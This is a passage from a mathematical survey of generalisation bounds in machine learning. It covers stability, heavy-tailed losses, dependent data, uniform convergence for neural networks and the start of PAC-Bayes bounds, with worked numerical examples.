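Since e^x ≤ √(1 + 2x)·e^(4x²) for |x| ≤ 1/4, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality leaves two quantities to bound:

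E[exp(8t² Σᵢ hᵢ²)] and E[∏ᵢ (1 + 2thᵢ)].

McDiarmid's inequality bounds the first. The square root of Σᵢ hᵢ² has mean at most nβ/2, and flipping one sign changes it by at most √n·β, so its fluctuations are also of order nβ. The same argument works for −t.

The second quantity equals the expected number of fixed points of a random map. Let aᵢ = 2tqᵢ and draw independent U₁, …, Uₙ uniformly from [−1, 1]. The map sends a sign vector x to the vector whose i-th entry is +1 if Uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x) and −1 otherwise. The probability that x maps to itself is

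∏ᵢ (1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2,

and adding this up over all 2ⁿ sign vectors gives exactly the required mean.

Now suppose that x is a fixed point, and let y differ from x in s signs. For y to be a fixed point too, each of the s corresponding Uᵢ must lie between aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(y), which are at most 2c(s − 1)/n apart. This has probability at most of order (2cs/n)^s, and there are at most (en/s)^s such y. The powers of n cancel, and for small c the expected number K of further fixed points is below 2. If N is the number of fixed points, then E[N(N − 1)] ≤ K·E[N]. Since N ≤ 1 + N(N − 1)/2, this gives E[N] ≤ 2/(2 − K) for every n.

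To extend the result to general examples, we pair each example with an independent copy and use a random sign to choose between them. Given the pairs, the sum depends only on the signs. The qᵢ may no longer have mean zero, but by McDiarmid's inequality, correcting their means adds only another term of order pnβ.

### What the constant 33 costs

Combining the moment bound with Markov's inequality at p = log(1/δ) bounds the gap by e·(33γ log(1/δ) + L√(2 log(1/δ)/n)) for δ ≤ e^(−2). This bound is 4.2 in the worked case. The paper's version uses log(e²/δ), so it holds for every δ, and gives 6.0.

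At γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the new bound is smaller than the one from McDiarmid's inequality only above about 19,000 examples, where both are still vacuous. The new bound is more useful when γ shrinks with n. If γ = 1/√n, it falls below 1 at about 178,000 examples, whereas the bound from McDiarmid's inequality is about 3 for every large n.

### A learner that attains the bound

No general argument can improve on this order of magnitude. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) constructed stable algorithms with a gap of order γ + L/√n. The lower bound holds only with constant probability, so it left open whether γ has to be multiplied by log(1/δ).

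Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, showed in August that it does. For every large n and every γ ≤ L, there is one learning problem and one γ-stable algorithm such that

Pr(R(f̂) − R_n(f̂) ≥ c′·min{L, γp + L√(p/n)}) ≥ e^(−p)

for all p from 1 to cn. Setting p = log(1/δ) gives the upper bound again, up to constants.

A simpler construction fails because the loss must stay within its range. Let T be the sum of n random signs in the training data, and let the learner shift its predictions by γT times the sign of the test point. The gap is γT²/n, which has the right order γp when T is about √(np). But the shift is then γ√(np), which exceeds L exactly when γp exceeds L√(p/n).

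Dewasurendra instead gives every input a huge number of independent random signs, or features. The score of a feature is the sum of its values over the training sample. Scores of n/4 or more are extremely rare for any one feature, but with exponentially many features we can tune the probability that exactly one reaches this level. The learner gives feature j an amplitude aⱼ that is zero below a threshold and rises with the score to a cap of order γp. It then lowers its loss at x by a quarter of

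H(x) = maxⱼ aⱼxⱼ − maxⱼ(−aⱼxⱼ).

Replacing one example changes every amplitude by at most γ, and therefore H/4 by at most γ/2, regardless of the number of features. On new data H has mean zero, because H(−x) = −H(x). But if exactly one feature has a non-zero amplitude a, H(x) equals a times that feature and has a training average of at least a/4. The training loss is therefore too low by order γp.

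Features with caps at p = 16, 64, 256 and so on cover all confidence levels within a single problem. The predictor also includes a random sign, which produces ordinary sampling error, and stores the training points, which gives a gap of order γ on typical samples.

*Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) proved a matching lower bound for every p ≥ 1, with c′ = 1/256. Both lower bounds have small constants. In the worked case, a fixed predictor whose loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a gap above 0.0116 on 1% of samples. The largest gap a stable algorithm can have at δ = 0.01 therefore lies between 0.012 and 0.17.

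### Strongly convex losses and the rate 1/n

For a learner with parameters w in a closed convex set, suppose that the loss is G-Lipschitz and λ-strongly convex in w, meaning that it remains convex after we subtract (λ/2)‖w‖². Let ŵ and ŵ′ be the empirical minimisers on two samples that differ in one example. Strong convexity gives

(λ/2)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖² ≤ R_n(ŵ′) − R_n(ŵ) ≤ 2G‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖/n.

The second inequality holds because ŵ′ minimises an average that differs from R_n in only one term. So the minimisers are at most 4G/(λn) apart, and γ = 4G²/(λn).

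For an ERM, the expected excess risk is at most the expected gap, which is at most 4G²/(λn). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues obtained this rate in *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2009). Since the excess risk is non-negative, Markov's inequality bounds it by 4G²/(λnδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The general bound on the gap cannot give a 1/n rate, because its sampling term is of order 1/√n.

*Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) avoids this term by using the Bernstein condition. Strong convexity implies the condition with B = 2G²/λ. This follows because the squared excess loss is at most G²‖w − w⋆‖², where w⋆ minimises the risk, and ‖w − w⋆‖² is at most 2/λ times the excess risk. The resulting bound is of order G² log n · log(1/δ)/(λn).

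In November 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed this log n as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the set satisfies

R(w) − R(w⋆) ≤ 1310·G² log(e²/δ)/(λn) + G√(2ω/λ),

where ω is the optimisation error of w. This matches the expected rate of 2009 with only a logarithmic dependence on δ. The proof applies their concentration theorem to the lowest empirical risk. Replacing one example changes this number, and the amount of that change depends only slightly on any other example, because neighbouring samples have nearby minimisers.

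The constant again matters in practice. For G = 1, λ = 0.1, n = 1,000,000 and ω = 0, the new bound is smaller than the one from Markov's inequality only for δ below about 0.0003. At δ = 0.01, the new bound is 0.087 and Markov's inequality gives 0.004. At δ = 0.000001, the new bound is 0.21 and Markov's inequality gives 40.

Making the optimisation term small takes many training steps because ω enters the bound through a square root. A projected subgradient method, which moves back into the allowed set after each step, reaches ω of order G²/(λT) after T steps. It therefore needs T of order n² to bring the optimisation term down to order G²/(λn).

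### Stochastic gradient descent on a convex loss

SGD draws a training example at each step and moves the weights by η_t times the negative gradient of its loss. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that this is stable without assuming that training reaches a minimum. Compare two runs on samples that differ in one example, using the same random draws. If the loss is convex and its gradient is β-Lipschitz, a step with η_t ≤ 2/β on a shared example never moves the two weight vectors further apart. A step on the example that differs adds at most 2Gη_t to their distance, and this happens with probability 1/n. After T steps the expected loss at any point therefore differs by at most

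γ = (2G²/n)·(η₁ + … + η_T).

For G = 1, n = 10,000 and a constant step size of 0.01, γ reaches 0.01 after 5,000 steps, or half a pass through the data.

This γ averages over the random draws, so it bounds the gap only on average over seeds. In a single run where example j is drawn Kⱼ times, replacing it changes the loss by at most 2G²ηKⱼ. After 10,000 draws in the numerical example, these bounds average 0.02, but the most frequent example occurs about seven times, so its bound is about 0.14. Feldman and Vondrák showed in 2019 that such variation increases the generalisation bound by at most a logarithmic factor. The November theorem of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen reduces the increase further, because its stability term depends on the root mean square of the per-example bounds, here about 0.028, instead of their maximum.

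*Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies training by m machines that each hold n examples and exchange weights with their neighbours. Earlier bounds in expectation, combined with Markov's inequality, gave a bound of order 1/(δ√(mn)) with probability 1 − δ. For convex losses, the paper replaces 1/δ with log(1/δ), up to a factor of log(mn) that comes from the older stability theorem.

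### Why neural networks are harder

The training loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights. A gradient step on a shared example can then increase the distance between the two runs by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ. With a constant step size, the expected distance D_t satisfies

D_(t+1) ≤ (1 + ηβ)·D_t + 2Gη/n,

so the bound on the stability becomes

γ = 2G²·((1 + ηβ)^T − 1)/(βn).

With β = 1 and the other values as before, γ reaches 0.01 after about 400 steps instead of 5,000. It exceeds 1 after about 860 steps, less than a tenth of a pass. If the step sizes shrink like c/t, γ grows on the order of T^(βc) instead of exponentially. Wang and colleagues also derive high-probability bounds for non-convex losses, but any bound that relies on this argument gets looser as training continues.

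The problem goes beyond the proof. Suppose a network is large enough to fit every training label, even a wrong one, and the input x occurs once in the sample. Changing the label of x from y to y′ and retraining makes the network predict y′ at x. The zero-one loss at (x, y) then rises from 0 to 1, so γ = 1. Zhao also warns that uniform stability can be too strong a condition for large non-convex models.

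For a deterministic classifier under the zero-one loss, γ must be 0 or 1, because the loss at a point either stays the same or changes by 1. A useful bound therefore requires a continuous loss or randomised predictions.

Other work replaces convexity with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires a function's excess over its minimum to be at most a constant times its squared gradient norm. Non-convex functions with many minimisers can satisfy this condition, but it does not make the choice among those minimisers stable. Zhu and colleagues claimed in 2025 that, under this condition and smoothness, replacing one example changes the loss gradient at an empirical minimiser by order 1/n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen disproved this with a three-dimensional example in which the gradient changes by 2 − 1/n. Their own bounds for smooth losses cover all empirical minimisers without assuming stability,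 but require the condition to hold for the empirical risk at every w, which is hard to verify for a network.

Differential privacy gives a stability guarantee that does not depend on convexity. A randomised prediction rule is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any prediction by a factor of at most e^ε. For losses in [0, 1], Feldman and Vondrák note that the rule's average loss at each point has uniform stability γ = e^ε − 1. With ε = 0.01, γ is about 0.01. For 10,000 examples, the second-moment argument then bounds the generalisation gap of the averaged loss by 0.17 with probability at least 99%, whatever the network's architecture. The randomness needed for privacy may increase the training error, which this bound does not limit.

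## What changes when losses are unbounded or data are dependent?

If losses are unbounded, a few extreme examples can dominate an average, and the error of an ERM can then grow like a power of 1/δ instead of its logarithm. If examples depend on each other, n of them carry less information than n independent ones, so the bounds hold with a smaller effective sample size.

### When averages have heavy tails

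For n = 10,000 independent numbers with variance σ², Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the sample mean lies within σ/√(nδ) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.0001, that distance is σ. If the numbers are normally distributed, the error is at most about 0.043σ with the same probability.

Finite variance alone can't give a much better guarantee. Suppose each number is 0 except with probability 10⁻⁸, when it is 10,000σ or −10,000σ with equal probability. The variance is σ². If each sample has 10,000 numbers, about one sample in 10,000 contains an extreme number, and its mean is then wrong by σ.

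The sample mean is also the ERM for squared loss over all constant predictors. Its excess risk is its squared distance from the true mean, which averages σ²/n = 0.0001σ². By Markov's inequality, the excess risk is at least σ² with probability at most δ = 0.0001, and in this example it reaches σ² with about that probability.

Median-of-means restores the logarithm. Split the numbers into k blocks, average each block, and take the median of the k averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block average is wrong by more than 2σ√(k/n) with probability at most 1/4. The median can be wrong by that much only if at least half of the blocks are, which by Hoeffding's inequality has probability at most e^(−k/8). Choosing k = 8 log(1/δ) gives an error of at most

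σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

In the example, this gives 74 blocks of 135 numbers and an error of at most 0.172σ. An extreme number spoils only one block. However, the number of blocks depends on δ, so we have to choose δ before computing the estimate.

Another remedy is to clip every number to [−τ, τ]. If the numbers have mean square at most s², clipping changes their true mean by at most s²/(4τ), and Bernstein's inequality applies to the clipped numbers. A larger τ reduces this bias but gives extreme numbers more influence. With the best τ, the average of the clipped numbers is within 2s√(log(2/δ)/n) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For the n and δ used here, τ is about 27s and the error is at most 0.063s.

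### Truncating a class of losses

When losses are unbounded, it is harder to control how far the empirical risk exceeds the true risk than the reverse. If losses are non-negative, R(f) − ℓ_f(z) never exceeds R(f), however large the loss is. Bousquet's inequality requires only an upper bound on this difference, so it still applies to Z when the risks are bounded and the variances finite. The main difficulty is the other part of the ERM bound, R_n(f⋆) − R(f⋆), because a few huge losses can raise the best predictor's empirical risk far above its true risk. In the example, the best constant is 0, and one extreme value raises its empirical risk from 0 to 10,000σ², although its true risk is σ².

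A bound on the supremum of |R(f) − R_n(f)|, which we call U, has to cover both directions. Let the envelope F(z) be the largest absolute loss at z of any predictor in the class. Ding, Li and Xue (2024), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, bound E[U] by truncating at a level M. Besides the usual entropy integral, their bound contains terms of order

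MK/n + E[F · 1(F > M)],

where K is the average logarithm of a covering number. If F has a finite m-th moment, the second term is of order M^(1−m), and the best M gives (K/n)^(1−1/m). For m = 2 this is the usual √(K/n). For m = 1.5, when the variance may be infinite, it is (K/n)^(1/3). At K/n = 0.01, the two rates are 0.1 and 0.22.

This controls only the mean. For the tail, Adamczak (2008) extended Talagrand's inequality to envelopes with exponential tails. Let ‖F‖ be the smallest c for which E[exp(F/c)] ≤ 2. If every loss has variance at most σ², then for any η and ζ between 0 and 1,

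Pr(U > (1 + η)E[U] + s) ≤ exp(−ns²/(2(1 + ζ)σ²)) + 3 exp(−ns/(C·log(n)·‖F‖)),

where C depends on η and ζ. The Gaussian part is almost the same as for bounded losses. In the other part, the bound on the losses gives way to log(n)·‖F‖, the typical size of the largest envelope value in the sample. The dependence on δ therefore remains logarithmic. For tails that decay like exp(−x^α) with α < 1, log(1/δ) becomes log(1/δ)^(1/α), which still grows more slowly than any power of 1/δ.

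In *Non-Asymptotic Estimates of the Minimal Risk in Statistical Learning*, Wu and Yang (2026) obtain a one-sided bound without the log n factor (9.2 at n = 10,000). They truncate the losses and replace everything beyond the truncation level with one envelope variable, so Bernstein's inequality for that variable is enough.

### A bound that does not depend on the number of weights

Wu and Yang mainly study the gap between the lowest empirical risk in a class and the lowest true risk, R(f⋆). The argument is short in one direction. The lowest empirical risk is at most R_n(f⋆), so it can exceed R(f⋆) by more than ε only if R_n(f⋆) does. Since f⋆ is fixed, we only need to bound the deviation of one average, regardless of the number of weights.

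For example, suppose losses lie in [0, 1] and the lowest empirical risk an architecture can achieve on 1,000 examples is 0.2. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 99% confidence no network of that architecture has risk below 0.152. Wu and Yang suggest using such bounds to detect quickly that a network class is inadequate. In practice, we know only the training error of the network that the optimiser found. If that is 0.2 and the optimisation error is 0.1, the lowest empirical risk is 0.1 and the bound falls to 0.052. If the network is large enough to fit all 1,000 examples, the lowest empirical risk is zero and the bound is useless.

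For unbounded losses, Wu and Yang use transport-entropy inequalities. Let μ be the distribution of the data and g the loss of f⋆. For another distribution ν, the relative entropy H is the mean under ν of the logarithm of the density of ν relative to μ. Gozlan and Léonard showed that the tail bound

Pr(average of g − E_μ[g] > √(2Vx/n) + bx/n) ≤ e^(−x) for all n and x > 0

is equivalent to

E_ν[g] − E_μ[g] ≤ √(2VH) + bH for all ν.

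A sample of n points from μ resembles one from ν with probability roughly e^(−nH), where H is the relative entropy of ν with respect to μ. A large shift in the average is therefore unlikely if every ν that produces it has large relative entropy.

To prove such an inequality, assume that g has mean zero under μ. A Taylor expansion of the entropy and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

½E_ν[g] ≤ √(H · [½Var(g) + (E_ν[g²] − E_μ[g²])/6]).

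If exp(cg²) has a finite mean for some c > 0, the difference between the two mean squares is small when H is small. The leading term is then √(2·Var(g)·H), which is the best possible. The resulting tail bound is the Gaussian bound plus a correction of order (x/n)^(3/4). For a standard normal variable with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.0001, this bound is 0.054, while the Gaussian bound is 0.043.

If only exp(cg) has a finite mean, Wu and Yang truncate g at a level l. They write ε(l) for the norm ‖·‖ of the part above l, and obtain

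V = Var(g) + 2ε(l)·√(2Var(g)) + 2ε(l)².

They state that ε(l) tends to zero as l grows, so that V approaches the variance. This is false in general. For an exponential variable with mean 1, ε(l) = 1 + e^(−l), so V stays above 5.8 although the variance is 1. The squared loss with normal noise has the same problem. The tail bound is still valid in these cases, but its leading constant is not sharp.

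Overfitting can also push the lowest empirical risk far below R(f⋆), and here the size of the class matters again. Wu and Yang require n to be large compared with d/ε², where d is the box dimension of the class, which measures how fast the logarithm of the covering number grows as the radius shrinks. If the weights are bounded and the loss is Lipschitz in them, d is at most the number of weights.

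### The small-ball method

Mendelson's small-ball method also exploits the difference between the two directions. For squared loss, let ξᵢ = yᵢ − f⋆(xᵢ). The empirical excess risk of f over f⋆ is

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ))² − (2/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ(f(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ)).

An ERM makes this at most zero. To show that f̂ is close to f⋆, we need a lower bound on the sum of squares, and large values only help. Write ‖f − f⋆‖ for the root-mean-square difference, and suppose that for some κ, θ > 0 and every f in F,

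Pr(|f(x) − f⋆(x)| ≥ κ‖f − f⋆‖) ≥ θ.

By Hoeffding's inequality, at least θn/2 examples have a difference of at least κ‖f − f⋆‖, with probability at least 1 − e^(−θ²n/2). The average squared difference is then at least (θκ²/2)·‖f − f⋆‖². For normally distributed differences, we can take κ = 1 and θ = 0.317, so with 1,000 examples the failure probability is at most about e^(−50). Because we count large differences instead of averaging them, we need no bound on higher moments. Extending the argument to all f at once adds a Rademacher complexity term.

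The sum with ξᵢ still needs a two-sided bound. For constant predictors, the small-ball condition holds with κ = θ = 1, yet the sample mean had a heavy tail because of the noise, so the method must be combined with a robust estimator when the noise is heavy-tailed. The small-ball condition is also restrictive for neural networks, because two ReLU networks may differ only in a narrow spike, and θ is then at most the probability that an input falls where they differ.

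### Huber regression with ReLU networks

The Huber loss of a residual r is r²/2 if |r| ≤ τ and τ|r| − τ²/2 otherwise. Its slope never exceeds τ in absolute value, so it limits the influence of extreme residuals in the same way as clipping.

Ding and colleagues study y = f_ref(x) + noise, where the noise has mean zero and a finite m-th absolute moment given x, for some m > 1. They minimise the Huber loss over ReLU networks with D hidden layers of width W whose outputs lie in [−M, M]. Let ñ = n/((DW)² log(DW)). If τ is large enough compared with M and the noise, and the noise has finite variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the distance ‖f̂ − f_ref‖ is at most a constant times

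√(τ log(2/δ)/n) + e_stat + e_approx + τ^(1−m).

Here e_approx is the distance from f_ref to the nearest network, and the last term is the bias from replacing squared loss with Huber loss. Up to logarithmic factors, e_stat is √(τ/ñ) for τ below ñ^(1/m) and ñ^(−(1−1/m)/2) for larger τ.

For m = 2, the best τ is of order ñ^(1/3) and gives an error of order ñ^(−1/3). A very large τ makes the Huber loss behave like squared loss, and e_stat is then of order ñ^(−1/4). At ñ = 10,000, ñ^(−1/3) is about 0.046 and ñ^(−1/4) is 0.1. If the variance is infinite, e_stat becomes τ/√ñ for moderate τ, and the best τ gives an error with the same power of ñ as a very large τ. The benefit of the Huber loss is then the logarithmic dependence on δ.

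The logarithm is possible because the excess losses are bounded, even though the losses are not. The Huber losses of two networks at the same example differ by at most 2Mτ, however large the noise is. The theorem holds for every large τ, but its confidence term grows with τ. With all constants set to 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.0001, the term is 0.063 for τ = 4 and 3.1 for τ = 10,000. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for squared loss, where τ is infinite.

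The required sample sizes are also large. For a network with two hidden layers of width 100, (DW)² log(DW) is about 212,000, so ñ = 10,000 requires about 2.1 billion examples.

An earlier theorem by Fan, Gu and Zhou (2024) had a polynomial tail for τ above ñ^(1/m). Ding and colleagues avoid this tail with a convexity argument. When f̂ is far from the best network, they take a point near the best network on the line segment between the two. Because the Huber loss is convex in the predictions, this point fits the sample at least as well as the best network does. They therefore only need to control the empirical process near the best network. The point usually lies outside the network class, but adding all such points to the class increases the logarithm of the covering number only slightly.

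For general losses, the same authors use Markov's inequality because their new tools bound only the mean φ(c) of the supremum over predictors within distance c of the best one. This gives φ(c)/δ as the high-probability bound. If φ(c) is proportional to c/√n and the excess risk is the squared distance, solving for c gives a distance proportional to 1/δ and an excess risk proportional to 1/δ². Applying Markov's inequality directly to a bound on the expected excess risk would give a factor of only 1/δ.

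If the envelope has m finite moments, the factor 1/δ can be replaced by δ^(−1/m). For m = 4 and δ = 0.0001, this factor is 10 instead of 10,000. Integrating the resulting tail bound gives the theorem for least squares, which bounds the expected distance. Without the integration, the result would be a high-probability bound that grows as a power of 1/δ.

### Mixing and blocking

Successive measurements of a patient, or successive tokens in a text, are not independent draws. Mixing coefficients measure how quickly the dependence fades. Let A be an event determined by the data up to time 0, and B one determined by the data from time k onwards. The strong mixing coefficient α(k) is the largest possible value of |Pr(A ∩ B) − Pr(A)Pr(B)|. The coefficient φ(k) is the largest possible value of |Pr(B) − Pr(B | A)|, and is a stronger measure of dependence. The coefficient β(k) lies between them in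 strength, and is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of past and future and the distribution they would have if they were independent. A process is α-, β- or φ-mixing if the corresponding coefficient tends to zero as k grows.

Blocking reduces the problem to independent data. We can split 10,000 examples into 500 consecutive blocks of 20 and treat the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks separately. Neighbouring odd blocks then have 20 examples between them. Replacing the 250 odd blocks with independent blocks that have the same distributions changes the probability of any event by at most 249·β(20). If β(k) ≤ e^(−k), this change is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The same bound holds for the even blocks.

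We can now apply McDiarmid's inequality to each set, treating a block as a single example. The effective sample size is 250, so for losses in [0, 1], changing one block changes the supremum by at most 1/250. At δ = 0.01, the added term is about 0.103, compared with 0.015 for independent examples.

Slower mixing requires longer blocks. If β(k) = 1/k³, keeping the replacement error below 0.001 for each set requires blocks of about 48 examples, which leaves only 104 blocks per set.

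Bernstein's inequality loosens less, because the average of 20 weakly dependent losses has about 1/20 the variance of a single loss, up to a constant. This offsets the smaller number of blocks in the variance term, so 250 replaces 10,000 only in the range term.

### Bernstein-type inequalities and deep learning

Kengne and Wade (2025), in *A general framework for deep learning*, start from a Bernstein-type inequality that covers several kinds of dependence. For a function g with mean zero, mean square at most v and absolute value at most b, it states that

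Pr((1/n) Σᵢ g(zᵢ) ≥ ε) ≤ C·exp(−ε²·n_eff/(c₁v + c₂bε)).

For independent data, n_eff = n, C = 1, c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 2/3, which gives the usual inequality. The table gives n_eff for other processes.

| Dependence | n_eff | At n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | n | 10,000 |
| φ-mixing, with Σ √φ(k) finite | n | 10,000 |
| α(k) of order e^(−k) | n/(log n)² | 118 |
| α(k) of order e^(−√k) | n^(1/3) | 22 |

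These sizes are only a guide, because the constants C, c₁ and c₂ also depend on the process. Alquier and Kengne (2025), in *Minimax optimality of deep neural networks on dependent data via PAC-Bayes bounds*, give an example with an explicit measure of dependence. Inputs come from one of two sources, each covering half of the input space, and the source switches with probability p after each example. The effective sample size is 4p(1 − p)n, which equals n when p = 1/2, where the inputs are independent. If p = 0.01, 10,000 examples give an effective sample size of 396.

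For some quantities, the effective sample size is even lower than 396. The share of inputs from one source has the same variance as an average of about 101 independent draws. This process is also φ-mixing, so the table lists its n_eff as 10,000, but the constants in the inequality grow with Σ √φ(k), which is about 70 here.

Kengne and Wade bound the expected excess risk of sparse neural networks at the earlier rates, with n replaced by n_eff. For the logistic loss and a 2-smooth target with four inputs, the rate is n_eff^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. At n = 10,000, n_eff^(−1/2) is 0.01 for independent data and 0.092 for dependent data with α(k) of order e^(−k).

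Although these results hold only in expectation, the proof goes through a tail bound. Let N be the size of a cover of the network class and c a constant. Apart from the covering error, the excess risk of f̂ exceeds twice its empirical excess risk by more than ε with probability at most

C·N·exp(−ε·n_eff/c).

Kengne and Wade integrate this over ε. Setting it equal to δ instead adds a term of order (log N + log(C/δ))/n_eff. As with independent data, a high-probability bound also needs Bernstein's inequality for the fixed competitor f⋆ and a bound on the optimisation error of the actual run. At δ = 0.01, log(1/δ)/n_eff is 0.039 for n_eff = 118, compared with 0.0005 for independent data.

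However, the proof also needs the Bernstein condition, which the theorem does not assume. Kengne and Wade bound E[h_f²] by a constant times E[|h_f|] and then replace E[|h_f|] with E[h_f]. With absolute loss and labels ±1 of equal probability, the constant predictors 0 and 1/2 both have risk 1, so the difference between their losses has mean 0. Its mean square is 1/4, so the resulting bound fails.

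For absolute loss, the expected excess risk is of order 1/√n in the worst case, because no learner can reliably tell which of two labels is more common when their probabilities differ by order 1/√n. The stated rate would approach 1/n for very smooth targets, so it cannot hold in general for this loss. The step used to derive that rate is valid for the logistic loss with bounded predictors and a bounded target, because the excess risk is then at least a constant times the mean squared distance from the target.

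## How tight are these bounds for trained networks?

For a standard image classifier, the confidence term is below 0.01, but the usual complexity terms are far above 1. The known non-vacuous bounds apply mainly to networks that have a short description or tolerate random noise in their weights. Even for these networks, an ordinary test set usually gives a tighter guarantee.

### The two terms for one image classifier

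With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, McDiarmid's inequality adds √(log(100)/100,000), or 0.007, to E[Z]. E[Z] itself is harder to bound. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained a fully connected ReLU network of depth 5 and width 1,024 on the MNIST handwritten digits. With 784 input pixels and ten outputs, the network has about 4 million weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, the union bound adds 30 to the training error. A VC bound of order depth × width/√n, with the constant set to 1, adds 23.

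The union-bound term falls below 1 only if we can describe the network in fewer than 144,000 bits, or about one bit for every 27 weights. To bring the term down to 0.1, we would have to describe the network in about 1,440 bits.

Norm-based bounds depend on quantities that change during training. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network on training sets of different sizes n, each time until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the product of the spectral norms grew linearly with n, and two norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore divided the test error by 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by about 4.8 or more. These results are for training on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

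### What a test set guarantees

Suppose a network errs on 150 of 10,000 images that played no part in its training. By Hoeffding's inequality, its risk is at most 0.030 at δ = 0.01. A sharper bound uses the relative entropy between two error rates,

kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If R_test is the error on n_test independent test examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, either R ≤ R_test or

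kl(R_test‖R) ≤ log(1/δ)/n_test.

Solving for R gives a bound of 0.019, which doesn't depend on the number of weights or the training method. A bound computed from the training data is a better guarantee only if it is lower than 0.019.

### Uniform convergence over the learned predictors alone

A class of networks contains many predictors that training never returns. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that leaving out all of them can fail to improve the bound.

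The tightest uniform bound covers only the predictors that the algorithm learns from a set of good samples, which has total probability at least 1 − δ. It is the largest |R(f) − R_n(f)| over these predictors and all good samples, with the good set chosen to make this value as small as possible. The predictor f may be learned from one good sample while R_n(f) is its error on another.

Their main example is a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is Gaussian noise in D dimensions with variance 32/D in each, so its squared length is about 32. The weights start at zero, and the learner takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to increase y·f(x). The weights on the two parts are then

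w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢ · (noise of example i).

On a new input, the first part contributes 4y to the output, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). If D = 1,000n, this standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies about 4 in 100,000 inputs.

On a training input, w₂ adds another 32y to the output because it contains that input's noise. If we reverse the noise of every training example and keep the labels, the output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

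Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample has the same distribution as the original. For any choice of good set with δ ≤ 1/4, both samples belong to it with probability at least 1/2. The set of learned predictors therefore contains one with risk near 0 but empirical risk 1 on another good sample. This makes the uniform bound close to 1, even when every predictor in the set has tiny risk.

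Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the training set size n ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000. When Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, the trained network misclassified all of these points, although its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. This evidence is experimental, because they did not derive the trained weights.

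### Replies to the argument

The result concerns the two-sided supremum. In the linear example, the one-sided supremum Z over the learned predictors is tiny, because R(f) − R_n(f) can't exceed R(f), which is small for these predictors. But this argument assumes the small risk that we want to prove. Standard tools don't separate the two sides. Rademacher complexity stays the same when we reverse all the random signs, so 2 Rad_n also bounds the mean of the largest R_n(f) − R(f). That mean is close to 1 here for small δ, so 2 Rad_n can't be much smaller than 1.

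Another reply is to apply uniform convergence to a simpler predictor. Setting w₂ to zero leaves a classifier with few weights, small risk and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this bound doesn't explain why the original classifier generalises. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, answer by splitting the risk of the learned predictor f̂ with the help of a surrogate g:

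R(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R_n(g)] + R_n(g).

Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle bracket. A separate argument must show that f̂ and g have similar risk. In the linear example this follows from the Gaussian noise, but for a network trained on photographs, we don't know the data distribution.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* notes that the theorem also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. The theorem does not contradict the classical result that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that learnability is a property of a class, whereas the counterexample concerns one algorithm on one distribution. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) review results on both sides in *Understanding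 Generalization Requires Universal Induction* and consider it still unclear whether uniform convergence explains why practical networks do not overfit.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a randomised predictor, which draws f from a distribution Q that may depend on the sample. The bounds grow with the relative entropy of Q with respect to a prior P, written KL(Q‖P). The prior is a distribution over predictors fixed before the data arrive.

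The proof begins with a change of measure. For any function φ of the predictor, Jensen's inequality gives

E_Q[φ(f)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(φ(f))].

Take φ(f) = λ(R(f) − R_n(f)) for some λ > 0. For each fixed f, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the mean of exp(φ(f)) over samples by exp(λ²/(8n)). Since P does not depend on the sample, the same bound holds after averaging over P. Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

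E_P[exp(φ(f))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n))/δ.

Substituting this into the change of measure gives, for all Q at once,

E_Q[R(f)] ≤ E_Q[R_n(f)] + [KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)]/λ + λ/(8n).

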